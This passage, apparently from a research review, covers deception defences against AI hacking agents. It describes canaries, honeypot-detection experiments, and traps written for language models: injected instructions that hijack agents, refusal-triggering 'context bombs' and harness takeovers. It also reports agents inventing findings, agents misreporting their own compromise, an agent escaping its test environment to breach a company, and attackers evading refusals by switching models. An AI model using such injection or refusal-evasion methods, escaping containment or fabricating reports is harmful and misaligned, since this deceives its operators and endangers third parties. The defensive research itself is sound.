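Removing the leak or replacing it with a canary stopped every export, but the canary also identified the attacking client and cut it off in 19 sessions. With a plain error page, the defender would have learned nothing and the agent could have gone on searching.

*Optional Traps* uses the exact McNemar test to compare the leaking version with the canary version. This test looks only at trials in which the two versions had different outcomes. If the defence made no difference, each of those trials would be equally likely to favour either version, like a coin toss. All 20 trials differed, and in all 20 the agent succeeded against the leak and failed against the canary. The probability of a result at least this one-sided, in either direction, is

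p = 2 × (1/2)²⁰ = 2/1,048,576 ≈ 0.0000019.

The p-value is tiny, but the result was close to certain in advance because each session used a new random key, which an agent had almost no chance of guessing in eight requests.

The error page and the canary had the same outcome in every trial, so p = 1. *Optional Traps* attributes the prevention to the repair, which is correct for this service. But the experiment couldn't have found any extra prevention from the canary, because the repair had already reduced exports to zero. Testing for that would require leaving a second, less obvious leak open and checking whether revocation cuts the agent off before it reaches that leak. Real networks always have more than one weakness, so a canary might prevent some exports there.

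Zero successes in 20 sessions also doesn't prove a success rate of zero. *Optional Traps* gives a 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate the range of underlying rates that fit a small sample. For zero successes in n sessions, its upper end is

z²/(n + z²), where z = 1.96.

With n = 20, this is 3.84/23.84, or 16.1%. Going by the counts alone, the agent's true success rate could be as high as about one in six. The design of the service makes the real figure much lower for this agent. The interval covers only chance variation, so it can't be used to predict how a stronger model would do against a different target.

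The same method gives a range of about 76% to 99% for the canary's result of 19 out of 20. The bigger problem is that the task told the agent where to look, including the route to the debug page. The experiment measured whether an agent would use a key it found in an expected place. It didn't test the search, which is where the decoys failed in the first experiment. The one agent that escaped revocation opened the page with the canary but sent a key that the service didn't recognise. It may have copied the key wrongly, and nothing suggests that it spotted the trap.

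### Cutting off one client

For the third experiment, the researcher moved the service to Google Cloud and added OpenCanary, an open-source honeypot program. No language model took part. A script gave the attacking client a valid key, checked that the key worked, and then made the client log in to the honeypot. The gateway in front of the service revoked the client's access 13 milliseconds after the honeypot recorded the login. The client's next export request failed even though its key was still valid.

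The 303 milliseconds run from the start of the login to that refusal and include sending the requests. An earlier version of the system took 266 milliseconds. Each figure is a single measurement on a machine with almost no other traffic, so responses at a busy company should be slower, though probably still far faster than a person's. A separate, legitimate client made 100 requests after the revocation, and all succeeded.

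With automatic revocation, anyone who can fake an alert can get an innocent client cut off. The gateway therefore accepted only signed alerts from the honeypot's verified address, and rejected any that were more than 30 seconds old or that it had seen before. Forged and repeated alerts failed in the tests.

The fourth experiment sent groups of agents against the service, with one legitimate agent working alongside them. In one session with the 9.7-billion-parameter model, three of the five attacking agents used the canary and lost access 39, 54 and 59 seconds after the service showed them the bait. The gateway refused 58 of their later requests. The other two attackers kept their access.

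No attacker exported any records in these sessions, but the defence was only part of the reason. In the session just described, all 90 export requests went to an address that didn't exist. In another, six agents shared one computer and completed only about five turns each before time ran out.

*Optional Traps* presents the narrow scope of revocation as an advantage. It is one for legitimate clients, but it also means that each alert removes only one attacker from a group. The attacker that failed to breach Perplexity used more than 40 disposable email accounts and about 290 proxy addresses, so blocking the address that set off an alert would have hindered it very little. Revocation is much more effective when the agents depend on a single stolen account, because disabling that account stops them all.

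### When a legitimate agent takes the bait

In one of the group sessions, the legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but opened the debug page anyway, used the canary key it found there instead, and lost its access. This agent ran on the 4-billion-parameter model, and a larger one might have followed its instructions more closely. When the 9.7-billion-parameter model played the legitimate agent, it saw the bait and left it alone.

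But larger models make the same kind of mistake. Smith (2026), in *AI Security Podcast*, reports that Tracebit's customers already see canary alerts from AI agents they have approved. Coding agents run on engineers' laptops with real cloud credentials and read much of what they can reach. Smith runs Tracebit, which sells a product for this problem, but the report also undercuts the company's main selling point, that a canary alert almost always means an intruder.

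Even rare accidents can produce far more false alerts than real ones. Suppose a company has one break-in a year and 200 coding agents, each of which accidentally touches a canary once a year. Only one alert in 201 would come from an intruder, and the security team would soon stop responding to the alerts.

Tracebit's product lets a company list its approved coding agents, labels alerts by whether one of those agents triggered them, and instructs the approved agents to avoid canaries. This should reduce false alarms, but it may give attackers two openings. If the instructions reveal which credentials are fake, an intruder on an engineer's laptop could use them to avoid the canaries too. Attackers also use the same tools as engineers, so a company can't tell from the tool's name whose agent set off an alert. Tracebit cites an espionage campaign in which Claude Code did most of the technical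 work.

False alarms do less harm to an automatic response than to a human one, provided that the response is cheap to reverse. Let p be the chance that an alert is real, D the damage that immediate revocation would avoid, and C the cost of wrongly interrupting a legitimate agent. Revoking access automatically is worthwhile if

pD > (1 − p)C.

If a takeover would cost 1,000 times as much as an interruption, the company should revoke access even when only one alert in 1,000 is real. The imaginary company with 200 coding agents is well above that threshold. The gateway in *Optional Traps* kept C low by suspending clients for only 15 minutes, which briefly interrupts a coding agent's work but gives a person time to investigate. For an account that processes customers' payments, C could be thousands of times higher, and the company would need better evidence than a single canary before letting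 software shut the account down.

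## What changes when the attacker knows about deception

Knowing that a network may contain decoys, without knowing what they look like, has mostly hurt attackers in tests on people and, in Tracebit's benchmark, on AI agents. Knowing how particular honeypots behave is much more useful. In one 2026 experiment, the share of honeypots that language models identified rose from 19% to 97% when researchers gave them a list of known signs.

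The 97% is less alarming for defenders than it sounds, because the models had to contact each honeypot before they could identify it. On a company's internal network, that contact often gives defenders enough warning.

### Warned people

The largest experiment on warnings used human attackers. More than 130 professional red-teamers (people paid to attack networks at the owner's request) tried to break into a simulated company network. *The Tularosa Study* describes the experiment's design, and *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses the results for 123 of the participants.

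Each participant worked alone for a day on a separate copy of the network, which had 50 real machines. About half the copies also had 50 decoys, which answered scans almost exactly as real machines did, but every exploit against them failed. Some participants' instructions included the sentence "There may be deception on the network." It was true for about half of the people who read it, so there were four groups.

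People who had both the decoys and the warning made the least progress. On average, they used EternalBlue, a Windows exploit that worked on several machines in the network, against real machines 0.87 times. People with decoys but no warning did so 2.90 times, and people with neither did so 3.87 times. If half the machines are fake, someone picking targets blindly will waste half their attacks. That explains some of the fall from 3.87 to 0.87, but not all of it, because the fall is more than three quarters.

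The warning didn't help people find the decoys. Only one participant correctly identified any, and that person also mistook several real machines for fakes. Warned participants aimed exploits at an average of 3.4 decoys, compared with 1.7 for unwarned participants facing the same decoys. They also set off their first decoy alert after 12 minutes instead of 21. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warning's vague wording sent people hunting for the deception, and one participant reported wasting a lot of time doing so.

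Of the 30 people who were warned, 11 tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of the 30 who were not warned. The researchers interpret this as lost progress. It could also mean that the warning made some people abandon a machine that looked suspicious, as a careful attacker should.

The evidence that a warning slows people down is weaker. Warned participants took an average of 175 minutes to aim an exploit at their first real machine, and unwarned participants took 129, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). The warning also had no significant effect on people whose network contained no decoys, although some of them blamed their failures on deception that didn't exist. The researchers suspect that their simulated network had too few of the ordinary faults that people might mistake for traps. Until someone tests that, the safest reading is that a warning works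 when the network also contains decoys.

The researchers also compared the groups on many measures and left most of the non-significant results out of the paper, so p-values just under 0.05 deserve little weight. *Exploratory Data Analysis of Defensive Cyber Deception Experimentation*, a later dissertation, analysed over 200 gigabytes of the study's network traffic and also concluded that decoys worked better when attackers knew about them. But it covered the same participants, so it isn't a replication.

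The warning may have helped the attackers in one respect, by giving them a reason to stop repeating a failed exploit. Screen recordings of unwarned people facing decoys contained 3,015 messages reporting that EternalBlue had failed, nearly three times as many as in any other group, though the difference was not statistically significant. These people had no reason to doubt the machines, so they often blamed themselves or their tools and tried again. Someone who knows about decoys can instead suspect the machine and revise the plan, which is the last of the four steps of adaptability.

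### What the 97% measures

At the Technical University of Denmark, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis gave their AI attacker a way to test for honeypots, rather than just a warning about them. In their framework, *Rouxii*, a language model reads the results of a port scan and chooses which tests to run on each service. Ordinary code runs the tests, and the model then labels the service as a honeypot, a real service or absent.

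In half the runs, the model received only the raw test results. In the other half, it also received notes pointing out any known signs of a honeypot and a rule for turning those signs into a verdict. The models, tests and targets were the same in both halves.

The researchers used versions of DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, each with roughly 30 billion parameters and small enough to run locally. They tested each model on eleven network setups, with different combinations of honeypots, a real login service and empty slots, and ran every test twelve times. They collected 1,544 reports, including those from two older attack frameworks run for comparison. Of these reports, 792 belong to the matched comparison.

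| Honeypot imitating | Identified from raw results | Identified with known signs and rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SSH, a remote login service | 98/144 (68%) | 141/144 (98%) |
| An industrial controller's web page | 82/216 (38%) | 215/216 (99.5%) |
| Three industrial protocols | 9/648 (1%) | 623/648 (96%) |
| All services | 189/1,008 (19%) | 979/1,008 (97%) |

In both halves, the software found at least one known sign in more than 99% of the cases it checked. The unaided models had this evidence but usually failed to connect it with deception, which is a failure of interpretation, the second step of adaptability. The extra text in the prompt supplied most of that interpretation.

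The prompt gave the model signs of a honeypot taken from published research on detecting them, and the honeypots in the test were well-known open-source programs from that same research. *Rouxii* concludes that the framing of the evidence in the prompt determines what the model detects, but "framing" understates how much the prompt contained. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) more precisely attributes the 97% to a prompt with specific honeypot-detection clues. A short program could check for such clues without a language model, and the researchers' own software recorded a rule-based verdict alongside each of the model's.

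So the jump from 19% to 97% is good evidence that supplied knowledge is valuable. An attacker has to write the list only once for every agent to use it. But we can learn little from the jump about whether an agent would work out for itself that something was wrong.

The results from the unaided models are better evidence on that. Gemma identified the SSH honeypot in all 48 cases and never mislabelled the real SSH service, also in 48 cases. It either worked this out from odd behaviour or remembered reading about this honeypot in training, and the experiment can't separate the two. On the three industrial protocols, where the models had probably seen much less training data, the three models together got 9 out of 648 right. An agent that was good at spotting deception in general shouldn't do so much worse on unfamiliar protocols.

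A more direct test of adaptability would remove the listed signs from the honeypots. An agent relying on the list would conclude that the altered honeypot was a real system, perhaps with more confidence than an agent without one. An agent that understood why the signs mattered might find other signs.

### Why the false-alarm rate proves little

With the list and the rule, the models wrongly called a real service a honeypot in 1 of 142 verdicts, down from 7 of 142 without them. This drop is encouraging for an attacker because it shows that the models hadn't simply become suspicious of everything.

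But the only real service in the test was SSH. A model that labelled every industrial controller and its web page a honeypot would have been right in all 864 of those cases, or 86% of the total. The models may well have been more discerning, but the experiment could not have shown it. The 142 verdicts also all concern one kind of SSH service, so they are better evidence of how consistently the models judged that service than of how they would judge a company's varied and badly configured servers.

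This gap matters most for industrial systems. *Rouxii* cites a census of roughly 150,000 internet-connected industrial devices, about one in five of which appeared to be honeypots or otherwise abnormal. An attacker who treated every device as a honeypot would avoid the traps but also give up the four fifths that appeared normal.

The study also measured the effect of a warning alone. Each run ended with questions, adapted from the Honeyquest questionnaire of Kahlhofer and colleagues, about what the model would do next to each target. The model answered once before and once after being told that honeypots were present. When the first answer was to attack, the warning changed it to avoidance in 23% of cases for the unaided models and 40% for those that had the list.

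Most planned attacks therefore remained after the warning, but this doesn't mean most of them were mistakes. The targets included real services, which an attacker should keep attacking. The framework also let the model attack the honeypot software itself, so a model that carried on had not necessarily been fooled. These were also answers to a questionnaire, and earlier evidence suggests that such answers can differ a good deal from what an agent does when each action has consequences.

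### Runs that stalled or invented findings

PentestGPT, an older attack framework, did much worse than either version of *Rouxii*. It correctly identified 106 of 1,008 honeypot services, or 11%. In most cases it never got far enough to be right or wrong:

- It reached a verdict on 382 services.
- It stalled on 511, returning no verdict at all.
- It invented a finding about the other 115, describing services it had never actually contacted.

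PentestGPT lets the model choose its own tools, and the models mostly chose general-purpose ones. These could connect to an industrial honeypot but did not support its protocol, so the honeypot waited for a valid request while the agent kept trying to get a reply. With DeepSeek-R1, a PentestGPT run took nearly two and a half hours on average, compared with about five minutes for the unaided version of *Rouxii* across the three models.

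The stalls wasted the agent's time, and the researchers count them as a success for the honeypots. But a real industrial controller might have stalled the agent just as well, and the test didn't include one. PentestGPT also failed to give a verdict on the real SSH service in 43 of 144 cases, so at least some of the stalling came from a weakness in the framework unrelated to deception.

The invented findings are worse for the attacker than the stalls. An agent that gets no reply can report that, and its operator can give it a better tool, but an agent that invents a plausible finding bases its next steps on an error. Anyone scoring these agents should check the network logs before crediting a verdict, because a model can correctly call a service a honeypot without having examined it.

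### Choosing targets on a budget

Recognising a honeypot helps an attacker only if it leads to better choices. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University built an agent that tries to break into as many real hosts as it can on a budget of a few dollars for model use.

The agent first screens each host and rejects the most suspicious. It then ranks the rest by an entry score:

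s = bV − (1 − b)P − μc

Here b is how genuine the host looks, from 0 to 1, and V is the severity of its known weakness on the same scale. P is the penalty for entering a honeypot, set at 0.438. The last term lowers a host's score as the agent spends money on it, where c is the number of dollars spent so far and μ is a weight that starts at 10 and rises when the agent spends faster than planned. The agent attacks the host with the highest positive score.

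Suppose host A looks 0.8 genuine and has a weakness of severity 0.9, while host B looks 0.55 genuine and has a weakness of severity 1. Before the agent has spent anything,

A: 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.438 ≈ 0.63

B: 0.55 × 1 − 0.45 × 0.438 ≈ 0.35

The agent starts with A. If it has spent five cents on A without success and μ is still 10, A's score falls by 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, to 0.13, and the agent moves on to B.

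Without the spending term, this is the earlier rule for suspicious passwords, with 1 − b as the chance of a trap, V as the gain and P as the loss. P is based on the average amount an agent with a simpler stopping rule wasted on each honeypot, about 44 cents. Triggering an alert doesn't increase P, because nobody in the experiment responds to alerts. The agent is therefore trying to spend less on model use and has no reason to be stealthy.

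The test network had 12 real hosts and 8 honeypots. The agent ran on o3-mini, an OpenAI model from January 2025, which could break into only four of the real hosts, so four was the best possible score. Each policy got three attempts at each budget. At $1, all the policies did equally badly, averaging 0.33 real hosts. At $5 they had separated:

| Policy, with $5 to spend | Real hosts confirmed, average | Spent on honeypots |
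| --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 3.66 | $0.18 |
| Equal budget for each host | 3.00 | $0.23 |
| Random choice | 2.33 | $0.20 |
| Full method without the first screening | 3.33 | $0.61 |
| Full method without the check after entry | 2.66 | $0.31 |
| Full method without the spending term | 0.33 | $0.00 |

In three attempts each, the full method confirmed a total of 11 real hosts and random choice confirmed 7. The difference is promising, but a few lucky or unlucky break-ins could change it considerably.

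Avoiding honeypots explains surprisingly little of the full method's advantage over random choice. The full method spent only two cents less on them. By the paper's measure, both policies attacked 58% of the honeypots available to them, so a defender waiting for an alert would have done about equally well against either. Without the first screening, the agent ended up with only one fewer real host over three attempts, although its spending on honeypots more than tripled.

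The spending term mattered far more, and it has nothing to do with deception. Without it, the agent had no reason to leave a host that kept costing it money, and it confirmed one real host in three attempts. An attacker improving an agent like this would do well to start by teaching it to give up, which would help equally against honeypots, patched services and hosts that are too hard for it.

The agent also checked each host again after breaking in. The first screening had caught only half of the honeypots, though it rejected no real hosts. The second check correctly classified every break-in, 8 on honeypots and 8 on real hosts. But it relied partly on whether the host could send data out, and the researchers had blocked outbound traffic from the honeypots while allowing it from the real hosts. If a company also restricts outbound traffic from its real servers, the same check would make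 the agent abandon some of its real targets.

### What recognition costs the defender

A honeypot inside a company's network can raise an alert and keep the attacker busy. Being recognised mostly ruins its ability to keep the attacker busy. In the Pennsylvania State experiment, an agent that never checked for deception after breaking in spent an average of 50 cents on each honeypot, while one that did check spent about 4 cents.

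An attacker that knows about deception usually still triggers an alert, because it has to interact with a honeypot to recognise it. *Rouxii* ran its tests against every honeypot it identified, and even the first screening by Xie and colleagues sent requests to the host. On an internal network, where nobody has a reason to connect to the honeypot, those requests can expose the intruder before the agent decides whether the host is a honeypot. In the Tularosa experiment, everyone who faced decoys set off an alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine.

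Honeypots on the open internet lose more of their value when the attacker knows about deception. Automated scanners contact them constantly, so the defender learns almost nothing from one more connection. Their main value lies in recording what an attacker does next, and an agent that recognises the honeypot and leaves gives them nothing more to record. Many are also easy to recognise. *Rouxii* cites an internet-wide study that identified 7,605 honeypots, 27% of which nobody had updated in the previous 31 months. An attacker with a list of known signs can most easily recognise honeypots that run a standard program with its standard settings.

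A defender loses the alert entirely only if the attacker can avoid touching any decoys, for example by finding a document that lists their locations. Any real repairs still work in that case, as they did in *Optional Traps*. An attacker can also avoid decoys without recognising them, as the first agent in that study did.

### What uncertainty costs the attacker

*SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) points out that possible decoys give attackers a reason to check a target before using a valuable or secret technique on it, and to try less valuable ones first. Both precautions slow the attacker down. This delay probably matters less for an AI agent than for a person, because a check may take the agent only a few seconds and cost only a few cents.

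A suspicious agent is likely to lose more by leaving real targets alone. In a network of 100 hosts, five of them honeypots, an agent that wrongly suspects 0.7% of real hosts passes up fewer than one. PentestGPT and HackingBuddy, the other older framework in the *Rouxii* study, each wrongly suspected about 19% of the real SSH services they judged. At that rate, an agent would give up 18 real hosts to avoid five honeypots. That is a bad trade on most networks unless a single alert would end the intrusion.

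Defenders can therefore benefit from letting attackers know that decoys exist, as long as they keep the details secret. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues expect decoys to be less effective if a company reveals which product it uses or where the decoys are. The *Rouxii* results support what they expect about revealing the product.

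## Traps written for language models

A defender can plant text on a network for an attacking agent to read. In tests, such text has made agents refuse to continue, abandon real targets, search endless fake folders and run the defender's code on the attacker's own machine. Companies that sell security products ran several of these tests. In one company's test, GPT-6 Astra still succeeded in 8 of 10 runs with all the planted traps in place.

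These traps are possible because the model reads the output of its commands in the same stream of text as the operator's instructions. A defender who controls the output therefore writes part of what the model reads, and can use it in four ways:

| Planted content | Intended effect | What it relies on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Injected instructions | The agent carries out the defender's command | The model treating text it finds as an order |
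| Refusal triggers | The model or its provider stops the run | Safeguards against forbidden topics |
| False information about targets | The agent passes over real weaknesses | The agent's need to believe most of what it reads |
| Time-consuming tasks | The agent uses up its budget | The agent's persistence |

Among traps written for language models, only injected instructions depend on the model obeying them. A false record saying that a server is patched, for example, can work on a model that ignores every instruction it finds.

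### Orders hidden in a decoy

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) described one of the first defences of this kind, a program called Mantis. It adds a decoy service to the machine it protects. The decoys included a file server that let anyone log in and a login page with an obvious flaw.

Mantis adds an instruction to the decoy's reply only after an agent breaks into the decoy. This keeps the instruction away from ordinary visitors, and the researchers found that agents were easier to steer once they had made some progress. Formatting codes hide the instruction from a person at a terminal, but the model still reads it.

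Mantis used its instructions either for a "counterstrike", which got the agent to run a program that gave the defender control of the attacker's machine, or for a "tarpit", which sent the agent into a fake file system that kept creating new folders. Instructions worked better when they presented the action as the next step of the attack than when they told the agent to drop its task. Openly malicious commands were unreliable because models could recognise them, so Mantis had the agent download a script and run it without reading it.

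Three agents, running on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, attacked three very easy practice machines. They captured the flag in 134 of 150 runs without Mantis and in 11 of 450 runs with it. Mantis's counterstrike or tarpit also succeeded in about 95% of runs.

The researchers chose easy machines because a short route to the flag gives a trap the least time to work. But the decoy was an even easier target than the real weakness, and the agents went straight for whichever service looked most vulnerable. Mantis failed mostly when an agent couldn't exploit the fake login page and moved on to another service without receiving the injected text. Like the canaries in *Optional Traps*, the injected instruction had no effect on an agent that found another way in first.

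No agent that entered the tarpit tried to leave it. The attacker's cost rose with the number of fake folders in each listing, because the model had to read them all. It rose much less for HackingBuddy, whose harness cuts off long outputs.

### Lies instead of orders

*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) extended the idea to 15 techniques, most of which don't give the agent instructions. A defender might plant a log entry about patches that nobody installed, a wrong version number, a long list of flaws that don't exist, or files that refer to each other in a circle.

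Some traps exploited the agents' poor sense of when to stop. In 20 trials, PentestGPT consistently followed a trail of 250 nested folders with tempting names all the way to the bottom. In another test, the researchers gave it one obviously good task, logging in with verified credentials, and padded its task list with irrelevant ones. Once the list held about 60 irrelevant tasks, it chose the right one only around 20% of the time.

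Across four models, individual traps worked between 55% and 68% of the time on average. A trap that used false information counted as working if the claim entered the agent's running notes, which is much easier than stopping an attack. The researchers therefore planted ten traps on each of 11 practice machines and had PentestGPT attack them from start to finish. It never got past the first stage. They report a 100% success rate for the traps, but even without traps, PentestGPT never completed both stages of the break-in on six of the 11 machines.

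Adding injected instructions to the other traps mostly made them less effective, because models recognised the manipulation. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues concluded in 2025 that injection might not be a reliable defence in the long term.

They also tested attackers who knew about the traps. All of these used GPT-4o:

| Attacker's precaution | Traps that still worked | Harmless content wrongly avoided |
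| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84% | Not measured |
| Relevant excerpts from the paper | 78% | 9% |
| Fine-tuning on 2,000 examples | 11% | 49% |
| Majority vote of several detectors | 14% | 25% |
| A prompt describing the traps | 1% | 94% |

The precautions that stopped most of the traps also made the agent avoid a lot of genuine information. Even the majority vote leaves an attacker exposed on a network full of traps, since the chance of falling for at least one in ten is

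1 − (1 − 0.142)¹⁰ ≈ 78%.

This calculation treats the traps as independent, but an agent that recognises one fake patch notice will probably recognise the next nine, so the real figure is likely to be lower. GPT-4o is also more than two years old, and newer models may make the distinction much better.

### Text that makes the model refuse

Language models refuse to help with certain subjects, and some providers cut off any conversation that contains them. According to Cox, malware authors exploited this before defenders did, by putting text in their code that made AI security tools stop examining the code. In July 2026, Tracebit used the same method against AI attackers. It placed what it calls a context bomb, a short text on a forbidden subject, inside a fake secret that also served as a canary.

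Text about dangerous biology stopped the leading Western models, and text about politically sensitive subjects stopped Chinese models run by Chinese providers. Tracebit largely avoided hacking as a topic, because an agent that has reached the secret is clearly willing to hack. Texts that caused a refusal in a short chat mostly failed once the model had read tens of thousands of tokens of other material. Tracebit therefore tested many candidates in a small simulated account and kept the few that still worked.

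The full test used the cloud account with ten planted routes of attack. Cox gives these results:

| Model | What the agent achieved | Without the text | With the text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Administrator access | 93% | 0% |
| GLM 5.2 | Administrator access | 64% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Any attack route | 90% | 0% |
| DeepSeek 4 Pro | Any attack route | 100% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Any attack route | 80% | 22% |
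| All five | Administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| All five | Any attack route | 91% | 15% |

Tracebit did 152 runs in total, so each model's percentage comes from about 15 runs if they were spread evenly. By the Wilson formula used for *Optional Traps*, zero successes in 15 runs is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 20%, so the 0% for Opus 4.8 doesn't mean the text always works. But the fall from 93% is far too large to be chance.

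The comparison runs had no canary, so the study didn't separate the effect of the canary from the effect of the text inside it. This hardly matters, because agents in Tracebit's other tests read ordinary canaries and carried on.

The attacker's next step is more uncertain. A refusal ends one run, but the operator can start another with a different model. Researchers at the security company Check Point saw an ARTEX operator switch to more permissive Chinese models after Anthropic's Opus 5.5 triggered its safeguards, according to IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026).

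Those models may allow hacking but still refuse to engage with Chinese politics, so a trap text on that subject might work against them. However, an operator who downloads an open model and runs it privately avoids the provider's filter, so the text can trigger only the refusals the model itself learned. The July study didn't cover models modified to remove their refusals, or any of OpenAI's models.

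### A false report and other dead ends

Tracebit's October study used a wider range of traps, including false information and time-consuming tasks. Seven models each started with a low-privilege cloud account and had two hours. The study tested them against ordinary canaries alone, each of nine techniques separately, and all nine together. Each combination of model and setup had about ten runs, for a total of 773. A run succeeded if the agent completed at least one of nine objectives, such as reading protected data or gaining more privileges.

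With ordinary canaries, 70 of 71 runs succeeded. With all nine techniques added, 13 of 70 did. The average conceals a wide spread:

| Model | Successful runs with all nine techniques |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8 of 10 |
| Claude Opus | 3 of 10 |
| GLM 5.3 | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek | 0 of 40 |

A fake security report that labelled real targets as canaries on its own cut the four weakest performers' successes from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40. It works much like the prompt warning in Tracebit's June benchmark, but a defender can deliver it and attach it to the assets that most need protecting.

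This lie is also unusually hard to check. An agent can run the exploit to test a claim that a server is patched, but testing a suspected canary may set off an alarm.

The report should therefore have little effect on an agent whose operator doesn't mind setting off alarms. It may even help that agent by listing the real targets. Tracebit gave every agent the same task, so the study can't show how agents with other instructions would react.

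Other techniques mainly slow the agent down. GLM 5.3 tried to break the encryption on encrypted files, and took an average of 31 minutes to reach its first objective instead of 4. It still reached the objective in all ten runs, whereas the agents in the Mantis tarpit wandered until the researchers stopped them. The 27-minute delay is more than three times the median warning that canaries gave in June, so it could be very useful to a defender who responds to the alert.

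GPT-6 Astra's runs lasted 81 minutes with all the traps and 9 minutes without them, though some of the 81 minutes came after it had reached an objective. The average cost per run rose from $5.55 to $21.77. With the traps, it succeeded in 8 in 10 runs, so each success cost about $27, which is little for an attacker with a valuable target.

Tracebit reports that traps made each completed objective 23 times as expensive. Most of that increase comes from agents completing fewer objectives, as the cost per run rose by a factor of only 1.6 to 3.9. Some attackers don't pay these costs themselves. In one ARTEX campaign that Cybernews describes, agents used stolen keys to pay for their own model use, so a trap that raised costs there would mostly harm the owners of the keys.

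How well the October results apply to real attacks depends heavily on which model the attacker uses. The FBI reported in November that attackers using ARTEX mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models, partly because they thought those models had few safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. Many current attackers may therefore be using models similar to the ones that failed. Astra's results are a better guide to what a well-funded attacker's model would do, and probably to what ordinary attackers' models will do once cheaper models catch up. Tracebit has found more capable models harder to deceive.

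In its October study, Tracebit excluded runs that ended in a refusal, a provider's block or a technical failure, rather than counting them as successes for the defence. This is reasonable, because a real attacker would try again or change models. The July traps, by contrast, were meant to cause refusals. If the October traps also caused some, the October study understates how many attacks they stopped.

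Tracebit also built the test account and wrote the traps. It is adding them to its product and describes itself as "naturally biased". The result for Astra is more credible because it is unflattering to Tracebit, but an independent group still needs to test the traps on a network that Tracebit didn't design.

### Files that take over the attacker's tools

ArtexPot, from the security company NebuSec, is a set of honeypots that attack the ARTEX harness instead of trying to persuade the model. They imitate things such as code repositories, backups and internal systems, and take control of ARTEX when an agent handles their files.

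Some of the files run hidden code as soon as a program loads them. Another honeypot used a previously unknown flaw in a tool that attackers use to recover exposed source code. NebuSec counted a trial as a success only if all four of its test programs ran inside the container, the isolated environment in which ARTEX works. @IT reports that this happened in 33 of 36 trials, always with full administrator rights. The trials succeeded in all 18 cases with the DeepSeek model and in 15 of 18 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The fastest takeover took 27 seconds.

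Direct prompt injection failed in all 8 attempts. This is consistent with a true success rate of up to 32%, still far below the 95% that Mantis achieved in 2024. The wording and harnesses also differed, so newer models' resistance may explain only part of the drop.

The 33 successes reflect ARTEX's design more than its models' judgement. All its agents share one container with administrator rights, unrestricted internet access, and the keys and passwords for the whole operation. In some trials, one agent logged a warning about a dangerous file and another opened the file, because the agents don't share warnings in real time. Some agents reported the takeover of their own environment as a weakness in the target. A developer could prevent most of this damage without improving the model by having agents open downloaded files in a disposable container with no keys.

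Inspecting files more carefully would help an agent less, because some traps contain no malicious code for it to find. NebuSec's seventh honeypot, a fake software kit for a company's internal service, led to a takeover within three minutes in all eight trials. In the last four, the kit contained no malicious code, only a deliberate flaw that NebuSec then exploited. ThreatCluster describes a similar trap in which a program correctly decrypts a password but also runs a command for whoever planted it.

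A little evidence comes from outside the laboratory. NebuSec put ArtexPot on its website on 15 November, and on 30 November it recorded five sessions in which it could run commands in a visitor's environment. Two came from ARTEX and three from a framework NebuSec couldn't identify. The sessions had only ordinary user rights, and NebuSec could not tell what the visitor's software had done to trigger the code or confirm that it had reached the underlying machine. These five sessions, perhaps from only two operators, show that the traps can work on real visitors, but they can't give a success rate.

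### The legal objection to hacking back

Mantis's counterstrike and ArtexPot both run the defender's code on someone else's computer. In the United States and many other countries, accessing a computer without permission is a crime, and being attacked first generally doesn't give a company the right to do it. Pasquini and colleagues kept their experiments in isolated environments for legal and ethical reasons, and offered the tarpit as a milder alternative. They pointed out that a careful attacker can run the agent in a sandbox, where a counterstrike achieves little.

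The computer that a counterstrike trap breaks into may not belong to an attacker. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that a security researcher was evaluating ARTEX when an agent escaped its test environment and breached an internal application at WorkOS, a platform for software developers. A counterstrike trap at WorkOS would have broken into the computer of a researcher who never meant to attack the company. Criminals also often work from hijacked machines, and a defender who takes over an ARTEX container may find keys stolen from other companies inside it.

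This objection doesn't apply to refusal triggers, false reports and tarpits, because they stay on the defender's own systems. A file with a deliberate flaw is harder to classify. The attacker chooses to take and open it, but the defender still has to exploit the flaw to get into the attacker's system. A company that only wants to know about an intrusion can use a canary, which doesn't raise this problem.

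### Whether training will remove the weaknesses

Criminals inject instructions into material that ordinary users' agents read, so developers have a strong reason to train models to ignore such instructions. The failed injections against ARTEX suggest some progress. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, argues that such weaknesses in AI security tools can't be fixed under the current design of language models. If so, both attackers' and defenders' agents will remain at least partly vulnerable.

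Developers want to keep refusals, but they could train a model to distinguish a user who asks for help with a dangerous subject from a file that only mentions it. This would also help legitimate agents, which can read a context bomb by accident. Tracebit deals with this by planting texts aimed at models the company doesn't use. Attackers don't need to wait for better training, because a harness could delete the output that caused a refusal and continue.

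Time-consuming tasks are probably the easiest traps for attackers to counter. The Pennsylvania State agent already lowered a target's score as it spent money on that target, and any harness could limit the time spent on one lead.

False information will probably remain effective longest, because an agent on an unfamiliar network has to believe most of what it reads. Training can still help agents detect it. The GPT-4o attackers in *Cloak, Honey, Trap* had to judge each text largely by its wording, whereas an agent with tools can compare a report with the network. If the report calls an account a canary but the logs show employees using it every day, the report is probably false. Astra's results are consistent with this kind of improvement, though they don't show how it recognised the traps.

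Tracebit expects its research to reach models' training data before long. Traps with published wording would then probably stop working first, just as honeypots with known signs were the easiest for *Rouxii* to identify. Defenders who write their own traps, such as a false report about their company's servers, should be able to use them for longer because the text won't be in any training set.

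## Decoys that answer the agent and copies that absorb its exploits
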